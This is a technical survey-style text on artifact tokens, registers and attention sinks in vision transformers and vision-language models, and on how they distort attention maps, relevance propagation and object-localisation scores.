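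Attention complicates relevance propagation because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the image. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* proves that the basic rule gives full credit to both, which doubles the total, and rescales the two parts to restore the sum. Residual connections can also cause trouble when large numbers cancel. If entries of 100 and −99 add up to 1, the rule assigns them relevance of 100 and −99 for every unit of credit. The total is right, but the separate amounts are too large to be useful. Artifact tokens could be prone to this because they have a few enormous entries that later updates may partly cancel.

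*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to attention layers and reports more faithful results than existing methods on several language models and on vision transformers. The method can assign relevance to vectors inside the network as well as to the input, so it can score both an artifact token and the pixels that contributed to it.

An efficient form of the calculation needs only one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies it to forecasting models, writes the relevance of an input x as

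$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x y$$

The tilde marks a gradient computed with changed rules at nonlinear functions, attention and normalisation. The change at normalisation matters for artifacts. Normalisation divides a token by its own size, so doubling the token doesn't change the output. Multiplying each entry of a patch token entering the last layer by its ordinary gradient and summing the results therefore gives almost exactly zero, however much the class score depends on the token. A common remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant. The token's relevance then depends on its normalised content, so a tenfold norm does not produce tenfold relevance.

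LRP can also account for the MLPs, which rollout ignores. When an MLP supplies most of an artifact's vector, LRP assigns most of the relevance to the MLP's output and traces it back through the neurons that produced it. This depends on the implementation, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* notes that early transformer versions did not redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks.

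### Crediting a token or its patch

Suppose a model's score for "aircraft" is 10. In the last layer, 6 points come from an artifact token on the sky, 3 from patches on the aircraft and 1 from elsewhere. A method that stops at this layer shows the sky as the brightest area.

Suppose that 4 of the artifact's 6 units came from the aircraft patches through attention in earlier layers, 1 came from the sky patch itself and 1 came from fixed vectors in the network's weights. After tracing to the pixels, the aircraft has 7, the sky patch 1 and the rest of the image 1. The unit from the fixed vectors belongs to no part of the image. The two maps differ because the late one assigns relevance to the tokens that the class token attended to, while the traced one assigns it to the patches that supplied their content.

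Many methods stop propagating relevance at a late layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped LRP at an intermediate layer because it needed only the relevance of attention heads. Later papers drew the relevance of the last attention layer as a map and called it partial LRP.

Tracing further back does not always locate objects better. The table shows how much the maps overlap with outlined objects in ImageNet photographs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores for the label-trained ViT-Base come from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and those for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 come from Bousselham and colleagues.

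| Method | Label-trained ViT-Base | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP traced to the input | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Partial LRP, last attention layer | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Last-layer attention | 46.4 | 43.8 |
| Rollout | 55.4 | 40.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | 62.0 | Not tested |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | Not tested | 47.5 |
| LeGrad | Not tested | 58.7 |

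On the label-trained model, stopping LRP at the last attention layer improved the overlap by 25 points. The version that continued past that layer used older rules that did not handle attention and residual connections well, so the result is weak evidence about *AttnLRP*. The 2020 paper's own method, which replaces the attention weight in Chefer and colleagues' formula with its LRP relevance, scored 62.0 when it combined all layers. The score dropped only about two points, to 59.9, when the method used just the last layer, and it dropped by the same amount when raw attention weights replaced the gradient.

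The advantage of stopping late was smaller on OpenCLIP, at 7 points. OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 is known to have artifacts, which could explain the smaller advantage if they spoil the late maps. But the two models also differ in their training, and the papers used different methods to explain and score the predictions. The 2020 paper does not measure high-norm tokens, which no one had yet described in vision transformers.

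### Tokens that matter without a gradient

An idle artifact can strongly affect the class score even when the gradient of its attention weight is near zero. That gradient describes a change in one weight while all the others stay the same, but in a softmax, raising one token's raw score sᵢ also lowers the other weights. The effect on the class score is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(g \cdot v_i - g \cdot o)$$

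where o is the head's output. In the idle case of the first table, g · o is the sum of the products, 0.417. The result is about −0.28 for the artifact and +0.32 for the object patch. Attention to the artifact holds the class score down almost as strongly as attention to the object raises it, yet the artifact is black on the gradient-weighted map.

Removing the artifact from this head would raise the other two weights to 0.67 and 0.33 and increase the head's contribution to the score from 0.42 to 1.37. This is consistent with OpenCLIP losing accuracy without its outliers. So a faded spot in the map doesn't show that the model could do without the token.

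Discarding negative values also hides tokens that lower the class score. An artifact with a gradient of −0.5 would lower the score by 0.35, but it would look the same on the map as a token with no effect. Chefer and colleagues discard negative values before they average over heads, so a token that adds 0.5 in one head and subtracts 0.5 in another would receive a value of 0.25 from these two heads, even though it has no net effect.

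### The DEX-AR artifact test

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) compared raw attention with a gradient-based heatmap on images where artifacts were visible. The method explains the answers of multimodal language models, which write one word at a time. For each word, it takes the gradient of the word's score with respect to the attention to the image tokens, then sums the results over heads and layers. Heads whose largest gradient on the image exceeds their largest gradient on the text get more weight, and the others get none.

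In the example photographs, the raw attention maps had bright spots in uninformative background areas. These spots were fainter in the DEX-AR heatmaps, which instead highlighted subjects such as a cat and a horse rider. The researchers call the artifact tokens "registers", but they did not compare models with and without added register tokens.

This comparison is qualitative. Bousselham and colleagues describe the artifact tokens' gradients as negligible, but give no values and do not count how often the spots faded. They infer from these small gradients that the tokens do not causally drive specific words such as "cat" or "horse", but gradients can miss the effects of the softmax. A direct test would remove or replace the artifact tokens and record the change in each word's probability.

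The weighting of heads could also explain some of the fading. DEX-AR ignores heads that respond more strongly to text than to the image, so any artifact in those heads disappears regardless of its gradient. For LLaVA-1.5, adding the head weighting raised the ratio of brightness inside the object to brightness outside it from 1.64 to 3.64 on a logarithmic scale. The comparison also doesn't show what happened inside the image encoder, where an artifact may already have influenced the other image tokens.

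The method's failures show why it matters whether credit belongs to a token or to its patch. When the models described boats, the heatmaps often highlighted sky and water. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a spurious link between boats and their surroundings. They may be right, but the sky tokens could also hold information from the boat, which would produce a similar heatmap. Replacing the sky with a different background and checking whether the word "boat" became less likely would help distinguish the two explanations.

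### The missing comparison with registers

No published study appears to score gradient-weighted attention, Grad-CAM, LeGrad or LRP on matched models with and without registers, although a brief search could have missed one. Darcet and colleagues did not include gradient-based maps in their comparison. *LeGrad* and *DEX-AR* compare explanation methods on the same model, so their scores cannot show what registers would change.

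The comparison would need little new training. The official DINOv2 repository provides models trained with and without registers, along with the trained linear classifiers that Baxevanakis and colleagues used, so class scores and their gradients are easy to compute.

A cleaner map from the model with registers can still leave out part of what the class score depends on. If the score depends on a register, as the results of Lappe and Giese suggest for large DINOv2 models, its gradient with respect to the attention to that register is large, but the map omits the register and rescales the patch values. A useful comparison would therefore report how much of the total credit falls on registers, and how much of that credit LRP returns to the image when it is continued to the pixels.

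## Attention maps in models that join vision with language or action

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Its image encoder is usually a vision transformer, so artifact tokens that form there can pass into the language model that writes the answer. The language model also has its own attention sinks, some of which fall on image tokens. A map of where the model attended while writing a word can therefore have false spots from either source, and fixing one source may not remove the spots caused by the other.

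### From patch tokens to an answer word

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. An image encoder, often CLIP, turns the image into patch tokens. A connector, typically a small MLP, converts each patch token into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. The language model receives the system instructions, the image tokens and the user's question as a single sequence and writes the answer one token at a time.

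Every patch in the encoder can attend to every other patch, while a token in the language model can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) uses this difference to explain why sinks appear in different places in the two models. In a text, all later tokens can attend to the first tokens, so those tend to become sinks, whereas no position in an image has such an advantage. The text token that receives the most attention is called the text sink.

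To explain a word in a model's answer, researchers map the attention from that word's token to the image tokens, often averaged over heads and layers. Each word has its own map, so a reader expects the map for "bird" to be bright on the bird.

These maps show only how the image tokens divide the attention they receive, and much of the attention goes to text instead. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink alone received 57% of the attention from the question, averaged over the layers measured. An image token with a quarter of the map's total brightness might therefore hold at most a tenth of the total attention.

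Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps for a word highlighted the object it named, but also unrelated patches. These patches were in the same positions whether the word was "knife" or "cup", and most were in the background. The word could not have caused this extra highlighting, so they looked for the cause in the image tokens.

### Spots inherited from the image encoder

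Luo and colleagues tested whether high-norm tokens from the encoder become bright spots in the language model's attention maps. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 300 image-question pairs, grouped the image tokens by their norm in the encoder, and recorded the attention each group received while the model generated its answers. Most tokens had norms below 60. Typically three to five per image had norms above 100, and these received about seven times as much attention as the rest.

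In a sample of 1,000 pairs, an ordinary image token received 0.15% of the attention on average. A high-norm token from the encoder received 1.13%, and a sink that arose in the language model received 1.27%. Four high-norm encoder tokens would together hold less than 5% of the attention, but each would appear as a conspicuous spot on an attention map.

Inside the language model, the two kinds of sink also have large values in different dimensions of their vectors. In the second-to-last layer, the sinks that arose in the language model had very large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same dimensions as the text sinks of the underlying language model. The encoder's sinks had large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, which Luo and colleagues found became prominent only after training with images.

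A correlation between norm and attention does not prove that the encoder causes the spots, because plain background patches might attract attention in the language model for some other reason. Jiang and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they changed only the encoder. They added a test-time register to the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, using 100 register neurons out of roughly 100,000, and did not pass the register to the language model.

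They then averaged the attention from the answer token to the image over all layers and heads. In the original model, the encoder's outliers appeared as spots on this map. With the register, the spots disappeared in the examples they show. The average score over eight benchmarks, which include reading text, interpreting charts and answering questions about photographs, was 46.2 with and without the register. No benchmark score changed by more than 0.8 points.

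The language model therefore did not need the outlier tokens for these benchmarks, even though it had attended to them. For a question about the "man closest to us", one cleaned map was bright in the wrong place, an error the spots had made harder to see. However, the evidence about the maps comes from examples, and Jiang and colleagues do not count the remaining spots.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, also studied LLaVA-1.5-7B but found that its language model largely ignored encoder sinks. They used a norm cutoff of 75 instead of 100, so they may have included tokens with less extreme norms, but it is unclear whether this explains the difference. The register experiment supports the view that encoder sinks keep their high attention in the language model, at least in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B.

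### Whether the inherited tokens are useful

The same papers disagree about what the encoder sinks contain. Luo and colleagues blocked attention to the image tokens inside the language model, so that the tokens could not share information, and read out the words each one predicted. In 300 photographs of cats, the encoder sinks were strongly associated with "cat", and ordinary tokens much less so. The same happened with 300 photographs of people.

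In another test, the language model received either only the encoder sinks or only the other image tokens. It did well on simple images with only the sinks, but it answered questions about details in complex images better with only the other tokens.

Fan and colleagues instead describe the encoder sinks as redundant placeholders. When they averaged the sinks of each image, the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across 1,000 images. A few very large entries may account for this similarity, as in the register that Lappe and Giese studied. A pruning test is more informative. Removing the encoder sinks from the input changed the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 52.8, and the score for each of the four task groups changed by at most 0.3 points.

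The two experiments are compatible. Giving the model only the sinks tests whether they contain enough information to answer a question, while pruning the sinks tests whether the model needs them when it has all the other tokens. The sinks may summarise the scene, but several hundred other tokens can supply the same information.

### Spots that arise in the language model

Kang and colleagues identified language-model sinks by their extreme values in the sink dimensions. For a token x with D entries, they computed

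$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

where 𝒟 contains dimensions 1415 and 2533 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They counted a token as a sink if φ was at least 20. With 4,096 entries per token, this means that a single entry supplies at least 400/4096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length. An average entry supplies 0.02%.

Encoder sinks are prominent in other dimensions, so this test should mainly find the sinks that arise in the language model. Luo and colleagues warn that research based on the test may still confuse the effects of the two kinds. Results about the tokens it selects may not apply to artifacts from the encoder.

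*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* compares InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which have the same image encoder but different language models. It counts an image token as a sink if the token receives at least 100 times the average attention for image tokens and lies outside the object in question. At the layer where these sinks were strongest, they received 2% of the attention to the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, a difference that the shared encoder cannot explain.

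The study covered ten models from four families. Extreme norms identified the sinks in only some families, but the direction of a token's key identified them in all seven models with substantial sinks. Once the average image key is subtracted, the keys of these sink tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink, so a query that attends strongly to the text sink will also attend to them.

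An intervention on four of the models supports this account. The researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image. In the three models built on the Qwen3 language model, removing the text-sink direction from the keys of the existing sinks reduced the sinks' share to zero, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Pixtral-12B, the fourth model, needed a slightly different edit because its image keys as a whole point away from the text sink.

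### Redistributing the attention

Kang and colleagues regard the attention on visual sinks as a surplus that could be better used. When they stopped text tokens from attending to these sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, performance hardly changed, but it dropped substantially when they blocked the same number of random image tokens instead. The sinks also had much lower norm-weighted attention than other image tokens.

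Their method, VAR, moves some of this attention to the rest of the image. It changes only heads that already attend mainly to image content, selected by the share of their image attention that falls outside the sinks. In these heads, it takes 60% of the attention from every sink and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

VAR improved all the reported scores in six models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs. The improvements were smaller in newer models such as Qwen2-VL-7B, which rose from 64.5 to 64.7 on GQA. When Kang and colleagues changed all heads instead of the selected ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored zero on every benchmark they tried.

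VAR takes attention from text sinks as well as visual sinks, so these gains do not show that the attention on the visual sinks was misplaced. Suppose a selected head gives 60% of its attention to a text sink, 6% to visual sinks, 24% to other image tokens and 10% to other text. VAR moves 60% of the attention on both kinds of sink to the other image tokens, raising their share from 24% to 63.6%. Of that 39.6-point increase, 36 points come from the text sink and 3.6 from the visual sinks.

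### Removing the sinks instead

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tests what happens if the visual sinks lose their attention and nothing directs it elsewhere. Let u be the direction of the text sink's key, scaled to length one. For each image token j whose key is closely aligned with the text sink's, the method changes the key to

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j \cdot u - m\right)u$$

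where m is the median of k · u over all image tokens. The key keeps everything except its unusual pull in the text-sink direction. Queries and values stay as they were.

The table shows the four models that have substantial visual sinks and can attend to the whole prompt in every layer. The test images come from V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs.

| Model | Largest single token's share of image attention | Text sink's share of all attention from the question | Accuracy |
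|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |

The attention maps changed sharply, but between 94% and 99% of answers stayed the same, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely moved. The attention that the sinks had held went mainly to the text sink. Attention to the object in question did not rise, although the object was now easier to see on the map.

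*Borrowed, Not Seen* concludes that the visual sinks had borrowed this attention from the text sink. But the softmax would produce much of this shift by itself, because removing one token leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the text sink, 10% to a visual sink and 20% to everything else, removing the visual sink raises the text sink's share to 78% and the share of everything else to 22%. Where the attention goes is therefore weaker evidence than the unchanged answers.

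The visual sinks' short value vectors help explain why the answers stayed the same. In these four models, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention to the image at the layer where they were strongest, but the vector they contributed was only 3% to 16% as long as the attention output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the typical image token's and pointed in roughly the same direction as the text sink's.

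To test Kang and colleagues' idea, the researchers also forced the sinks' attention onto the rest of the image. Attention to the object rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models, and the predicted probabilities changed more than they had with the key edit.

This is good evidence against the idea that visual sinks draw needed attention away from the object. It does not refute VAR's benchmark gains, because the test used different models and benchmarks, moved attention only from image tokens, and changed attention only while the model processed the prompt. VAR also changes attention while the model writes its answer. Its gains may come from increasing the total attention to the image in a few suitable heads, whether or not the image has sinks.

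Fan and colleagues obtained a similar result in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models Kang and colleagues had used. They deleted the language-model sinks from the image input, and the average benchmark score remained 52.7. The attention those sinks had received went to text sinks in the system instructions.

### Differences between layers

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, found that the first layers need an image token to attend to, but hardly depend on which one. When they blocked attention from the text to all 576 image tokens in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on GQA fell from 61.95 to 57.41. When they instead moved all of that attention onto one randomly chosen image token, accuracy was 61.98, about the same as in the unmodified model.

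Masking only the most-attended 10% of image tokens in the first two layers also left GQA accuracy at 62.0. In layers 9 to 15, the same masking lowered accuracy to 54.09, whereas masking the least-attended 10% gave 61.93. Bright patches in the middle layers therefore include tokens that the model needs, but those in the first two layers provide almost no information about the answer.

Text tokens could also take over as the attention sink from the second layer on. Blocking attention to the image in layers 2 to 7 lowered the average over four benchmarks and two LLaVA models only from 72.6 to 72.1, while blocking it in the first layer alone lowered the average to 65.2. *VisiPruner* attributes the larger drop to the value vectors of image and text tokens, which differ considerably at the input, so a text sink may not be an adequate substitute there.

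In *SAGE* (2026), the attention maps from early and late layers highlight nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while those from middle layers change with the question. Averaging over all layers mixes these patterns. Using only the middle layers should reduce the false spots in some models, but not in Pixtral-12B, which has a sink at one fixed position in the image in all but the first few layers.

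Gemma-4 is a more serious exception. Most of its layers can attend only to tokens within a limited distance, so the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. In the strongest of these layers, a few image tokens receive 63% to 81% of the attention to the image. Their value vectors have ordinary lengths, and their combined contribution to the attention output is at least as long as the output itself, because other tokens partly cancel it. Editing their keys changed Gemma-4-12B's predicted probabilities more than 100 times as much as key edits changed Qwen3-VL-8B's, and did not clear the artifacts from the attention map.

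The researchers then shrank the images until these layers could attend to the whole prompt. The text before the image now received 37% to 49% of the layers' attention, up from almost none. Shrinking an image also removes detail, so the test changes two things at once, but the result fits the idea that image tokens had served as attention sinks in place of text. A bright background patch can be nearly irrelevant in one model and supply most of a layer's output in another. The gradient-based DEX-AR maps would not show which case applies, because a token can affect the output through the softmax even when its gradient is small.

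### The BEHAVIOR robot policy

Vision-language-action models produce movements instead of words. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained for the BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which a simulated robot does household tasks such as making popcorn. The robot has a camera on its head and one on each wrist, and the model represents each image as 256 patch tokens. A separate part of the network, the action expert, uses these tokens to plan the next movements.

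To find out why the robot failed at tasks, the team mapped the attention from the action tokens to the three camera images at every step. The maps from the model they had built for the previous year's challenge were almost useless, because the same few patches received high attention in every frame from all three cameras. Maps averaged over whole episodes correlated at 0.97 with one another, even though the robot had been doing different things.

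The team traced the spots to the position embeddings of SigLIP, the pretrained image encoder. At one position, the embedding had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22. The 12 brightest patches received 31.9% of all attention to the images. The spots stayed in the same place because the network added the same large vector there for every image, whereas artifact tokens in other models tend to appear in plain background. Position embeddings had also caused the vertical stripes of outliers in DINOv2.

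Larchenko and colleagues gave the model several other places for surplus attention. They added eight registers to the encoder for each camera, eight extra tokens to the language model's input and four to the action expert's. They also gave every attention layer in the language model and action expert a learned sink, which has a key and a value but no token. Unlike image patches, these additions don't correspond to places in the picture.

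Adding the registers to the trained 2025 model was not enough to redirect its attention. The team had set the new tokens to have little effect at first. Early in the new training run, the old patches still drew the attention, and the registers had barely changed. A likely reason is that the trained network's queries already matched the keys of its existing sinks, and moving the attention elsewhere would hardly have reduced the training error. Darcet and colleagues had avoided this problem by training with registers from the beginning, so no other sinks were established.

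The team therefore moved the sinks by hand during training. They copied the position embeddings of the brightest patches into the registers and replaced each original embedding with the average of its neighbours. They also reset the optimiser's running statistics for these parameters, because these still reflected the old values. The training error rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps.

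After the change, the maps followed objects and the robot's grippers. In one example, attention concentrated on the bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for. But the published before-and-after maps show different tasks on different colour scales, and the later model had trained for 60,000 steps, so they are not a controlled comparison. The new scale also uses one colour for all attention above four times the average, so a remaining strong spot would look no brighter than the object. Repeating the correlation between episodes would be a better test.

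The new model scored 0.371 on the 50 tasks it shared with the previous year's challenge, up from 0.260, but the team had also trained it for longer and changed many other parts. They did not test the registers and sinks separately, and they say they have no evidence that these additions improved the robot's success rate. They do report that the maps became useful for debugging.

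## Whether removing the artifacts makes maps locate objects better

Larchenko and colleagues judged their robot's cleaned attention maps by eye. Other researchers have scored maps from models with and without registers against annotated objects, and the result depends on what the map shows. Masks made from attention weights usually change little, although one pair of models differed by 12 points. An object-discovery method that compares the patches' key vectors works much better on DINOv2 with registers. Maps of how similar each patch token is to the class token do not improve.

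### Scoring attention weights

Jiang and colleagues tested attention maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. They averaged the class token's last-layer attention over the heads, turned the result into a mask and compared the mask with the outline.

They reported three scores. Intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, is the overlap score that Caron and colleagues used for DINO's masks. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels, including background, that the mask labels correctly. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how consistently the map ranks the object's pixels above the others, so it doesn't require a mask.

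IoU and pixel accuracy can rank masks differently. Suppose an object fills 40 of 196 patches. A mask of 20 object patches and 10 background patches has an IoU of 40% and an accuracy of 85%. A mask of all 40 object patches and 60 background patches also has an IoU of 40%, but its accuracy is only 69%. An empty mask has an IoU of zero but an accuracy of 80%, so accuracy favours small masks.

| Model | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP |
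|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| DINOv2 with trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 with a test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| OpenCLIP with a test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 | 82.1 |

The test-time results are the cleanest evidence because the network's weights don't change. For DINOv2, moving the outliers into a register improved the IoU by only 0.6 points. OpenCLIP gained 5.3 points, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that it gained more because its maps had more artifacts. OpenCLIP's pixel accuracy fell by 1.8 points, which could happen if the masks grew to cover more of both the object and the background. Its higher mAP suggests that the ranking of the pixels improved too.

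The DINOv2 model with trained registers is a separately trained network, so its lower IoU does not show that registers harm localisation. The drop could come from a different random initialisation or course of training.

The scores also call for caution. Mean IoU often refers to the average of the object's IoU and the background's, which is always at least half the pixel accuracy. With an accuracy of 91.4%, that average would be at least 45.7, so the reported 33.9 is probably the IoU of the object alone. Even then, the scores conflict if they were computed over the pixels of all images together, because 33.9 and 91.4% are possible only if objects fill at most 13% of the pixels, while OpenCLIP's 40.0 and 74.2% are possible only if objects fill at least 17%. Averaging the scores image by image could explain the mismatch. Until someone resolves it, mAP is the safest of the three scores for comparing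 these models.

### Why a much cleaner map can score about the same

People see each patch of an attention map relative to the brightest patch, so an artifact can make the map hard to read. The same artifact may barely change a mask made from the map, because the mask depends only on which patches are above a threshold.

Suppose one artifact patch receives 20% of the class token's attention. The other 195 patches share the rest, with each of the 40 object patches getting 2.7 times the weight of a background patch. An object patch then has a weight of 0.82%, a background patch 0.30% and the average patch 0.51%. On the usual brightness scale, the object appears at less than 3% of full brightness, so the map looks black apart from one spot. But a mask of all patches with above-average weight contains the whole object and one wrong patch, for an IoU of 98%. Removing the artifact therefore makes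 the object clearly visible but raises the IoU by only two points. The mask loses the object only when the artifact receives more than about half of the attention.

Under Caron and colleagues' rule of keeping 60% of the attention, removing the artifact can lower the IoU, because the mask then needs more background patches to reach 60%. In this example, the artifact and the object together hold 53% of the attention, so the mask includes 24 background patches and has an IoU of 62%. Without the artifact, the object holds only 41%, so the mask includes 51 background patches and the IoU falls to 44%.

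Even with registers, a clean map may also highlight something other than the annotated object. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* shows a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, for which every last-layer head of a DINOv2 model with registers attended at least partly to the box. This made the mask ambiguous. When averaged over many images, the attention of the same model's heads was mostly on the centre of the picture.

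### Tests with matched training

*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* repeated the segmentation test on the same 4,276 images, with the average weight as the threshold. It used the public DINOv2 Large models, as Jiang and colleagues did, but registers had the opposite effect on two of the scores. IoU rose from 52.4 to 53.7, and pixel accuracy fell from 76.1 to 74.0. The mAP fell slightly with trained registers in both tests, in this one from 82.3 to 81.6. So on these images there is no good evidence that the public model with registers ranks object pixels better than the one without.

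On 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC, many of which contain several objects, all three scores rose, though mAP rose by only 0.15 points. Model size mattered more than registers did. Among the public DINOv2 models with registers, IoU on the ImageNet photographs was 65.6 for Base, 53.7 for Large and 55.6 for giant, so something other than missing registers makes the larger models' masks worse.

The best evidence in favour of trained registers comes from two other models in the same paper. Both are Large transformers with 16-pixel patches, trained from scratch on ImageNet with the DINOv2 method, one with four registers and one without. They share the training data and the main settings.

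| DINOv2 Large, trained from scratch | Mean IoU, ImageNet | mAP, ImageNet | Mean IoU, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without registers | 51.9 | 81.2 | 49.7 |
| With registers | 63.7 | 85.4 | 58.1 |
| Without registers, with focusing losses | 65.8 | 86.3 | 59.6 |
| With registers and focusing losses | 67.3 | 86.4 | 60.7 |

The difference of almost 12 points on ImageNet is far larger than the difference in the public models. The paper reports the two baseline results in separate experiments and does not present them as a test of registers. Each result also seems to come from a single trained model. Still, the results suggest that registers can improve attention masks considerably in some training conditions.

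The focusing losses are extra training objectives that link attention heads to regions of the image. The training procedure picks a random box, keeps only the heads that attend to it most, and pushes their output towards the output for a crop of the box. A second objective does the same for the area outside the box, using an image with the box masked. Together, the losses improved the masks by more than registers did, even in a model without registers. Artifacts are therefore only one obstacle to good object masks, and a method that doesn't target them can help more than registers do.

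### Finding objects from keys and values

LOST, the object-discovery method whose failure revealed the artifacts, does not use the class token's attention weights. It compares the patches with one another, using their keys, queries or values from a late attention layer. As Jiang and colleagues describe the algorithm, it has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of patches, and connect two patches if their similarity is positive.
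2. Choose the patch with the fewest connections as the seed. This works if the object covers less of the image than the background does.
3. Add other patches that have few connections and are positively correlated with the seed.
4. Keep every patch that is positively correlated, on average, with this set, and draw a box around the connected region that contains the seed.

The usual score is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the box matches an annotated object with an IoU of at least 50%.

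An artifact can cause an error in LOST's second step. Suppose 152 background patches, 40 object patches and 4 artifacts are each similar only to patches of their own kind. A background patch then has 151 connections, an object patch has 39 and an artifact has 3. LOST would choose an artifact, which has the fewest connections, as the seed and draw its box around part of the background.

The table gives CorLoc scores on PASCAL VOC 2007.

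| Model | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III Base | 11.7 | 27.1 | Not tested | Darcet and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP Base | 38.8 | 37.1 | Not tested | Darcet and colleagues |
| DINOv2 Large, trained on ImageNet-22k | 35.3 | 55.4 | Not tested | Darcet and colleagues |
| DINOv2 Large, public version | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 | Jiang and colleagues |
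| OpenCLIP, public version | 30.8 | Not available | 30.9 | Jiang and colleagues |

Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained each model with and without registers, and DINOv2 gained 20.1 points with them. The test-time result is stronger evidence about the cause because the model's weights didn't change. Moving the outliers out of the image and into a test-time register improved the public DINOv2 by 21.6 points, which was almost as good as training with registers. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the test-time register raised the score from 25.4 to 41.9.

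OpenCLIP gained nothing from registers in either study, probably because its value vectors already filter out most of the artifacts. Value vectors do not do this in every model. Darcet and colleagues also used them for DeiT-III, and registers more than doubled its score.

These scores depend on some tuning. Darcet and colleagues added a constant to the similarities by hand because features from different models are not on the same scale. Jiang and colleagues tried keys, queries and values from the last four layers and reported the best result. Choosing the best result requires annotated images. The comparison for DINOv2 is still fair because they tuned the models with and without registers in the same way.

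LOST scored 61.9 with the original DINO, and the registers of Darcet and colleagues closed about three quarters of the gap between DINOv2 and that score. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, the DINOv2 model trained from scratch with registers scored 58.6, and adding both focusing losses raised this to 61.6, about the same as DINO.

### One bad patch or a few among many

Removing the artifacts probably helps LOST so much more than attention masks because LOST starts from a single seed patch. If that patch is an artifact, the whole result is wrong. An attention mask combines decisions about all 196 patches, so a few wrong ones have little effect on it.

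Another test of patch features supports this explanation. Researchers train a linear classifier to label the content of every patch in ADE20k, a collection of annotated scenes. Darcet and colleagues found that registers raised DINOv2's IoU only slightly, from 46.6 to 47.9, and Jiang and colleagues found a similarly small gain, from 48.2 to 49.1, with a test-time register. Registers also hardly affected the local information in ordinary, non-outlier patches. A probe identified their position 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them.

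*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* includes a model whose attention-mask and LOST scores diverge widely. The model had registers and was trained using only the objective for the area outside the box. Its average attention map had a bright artifact in the top-left corner. Its attention masks had an IoU of 63.65, compared with 63.67 for the ordinary model with registers, but its LOST score was 42.0 instead of 58.6. Testing only the attention masks would therefore have missed the damage to the features. The artifact may not be the cause of that damage, because the training objective changed more than this one patch.

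### Similarity to the class token

Shi and colleagues measure something different again. Their patch score is the cosine similarity between a patch's final token x and the final class token c:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot c}{\|x\|\,\|c\|}$$

The score divides by the lengths of both vectors, so a large norm alone does not raise it. Convolutional networks have no class token, so the average of all the patch features takes its place. Point-in-Box measures how often the highest-scoring patch falls inside the object's box in ImageNet photographs with only one annotated object.

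| Training | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Image captions | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| DINO | 71.1% | 45.3% | Not tested |

Registers removed the high norms but did not raise the Point-in-Box score. The comparison lacks a chance level, which would be the average share of the image that the box fills. If boxes filled 40% of the image on average, a random patch would score about as well as these vision transformers.

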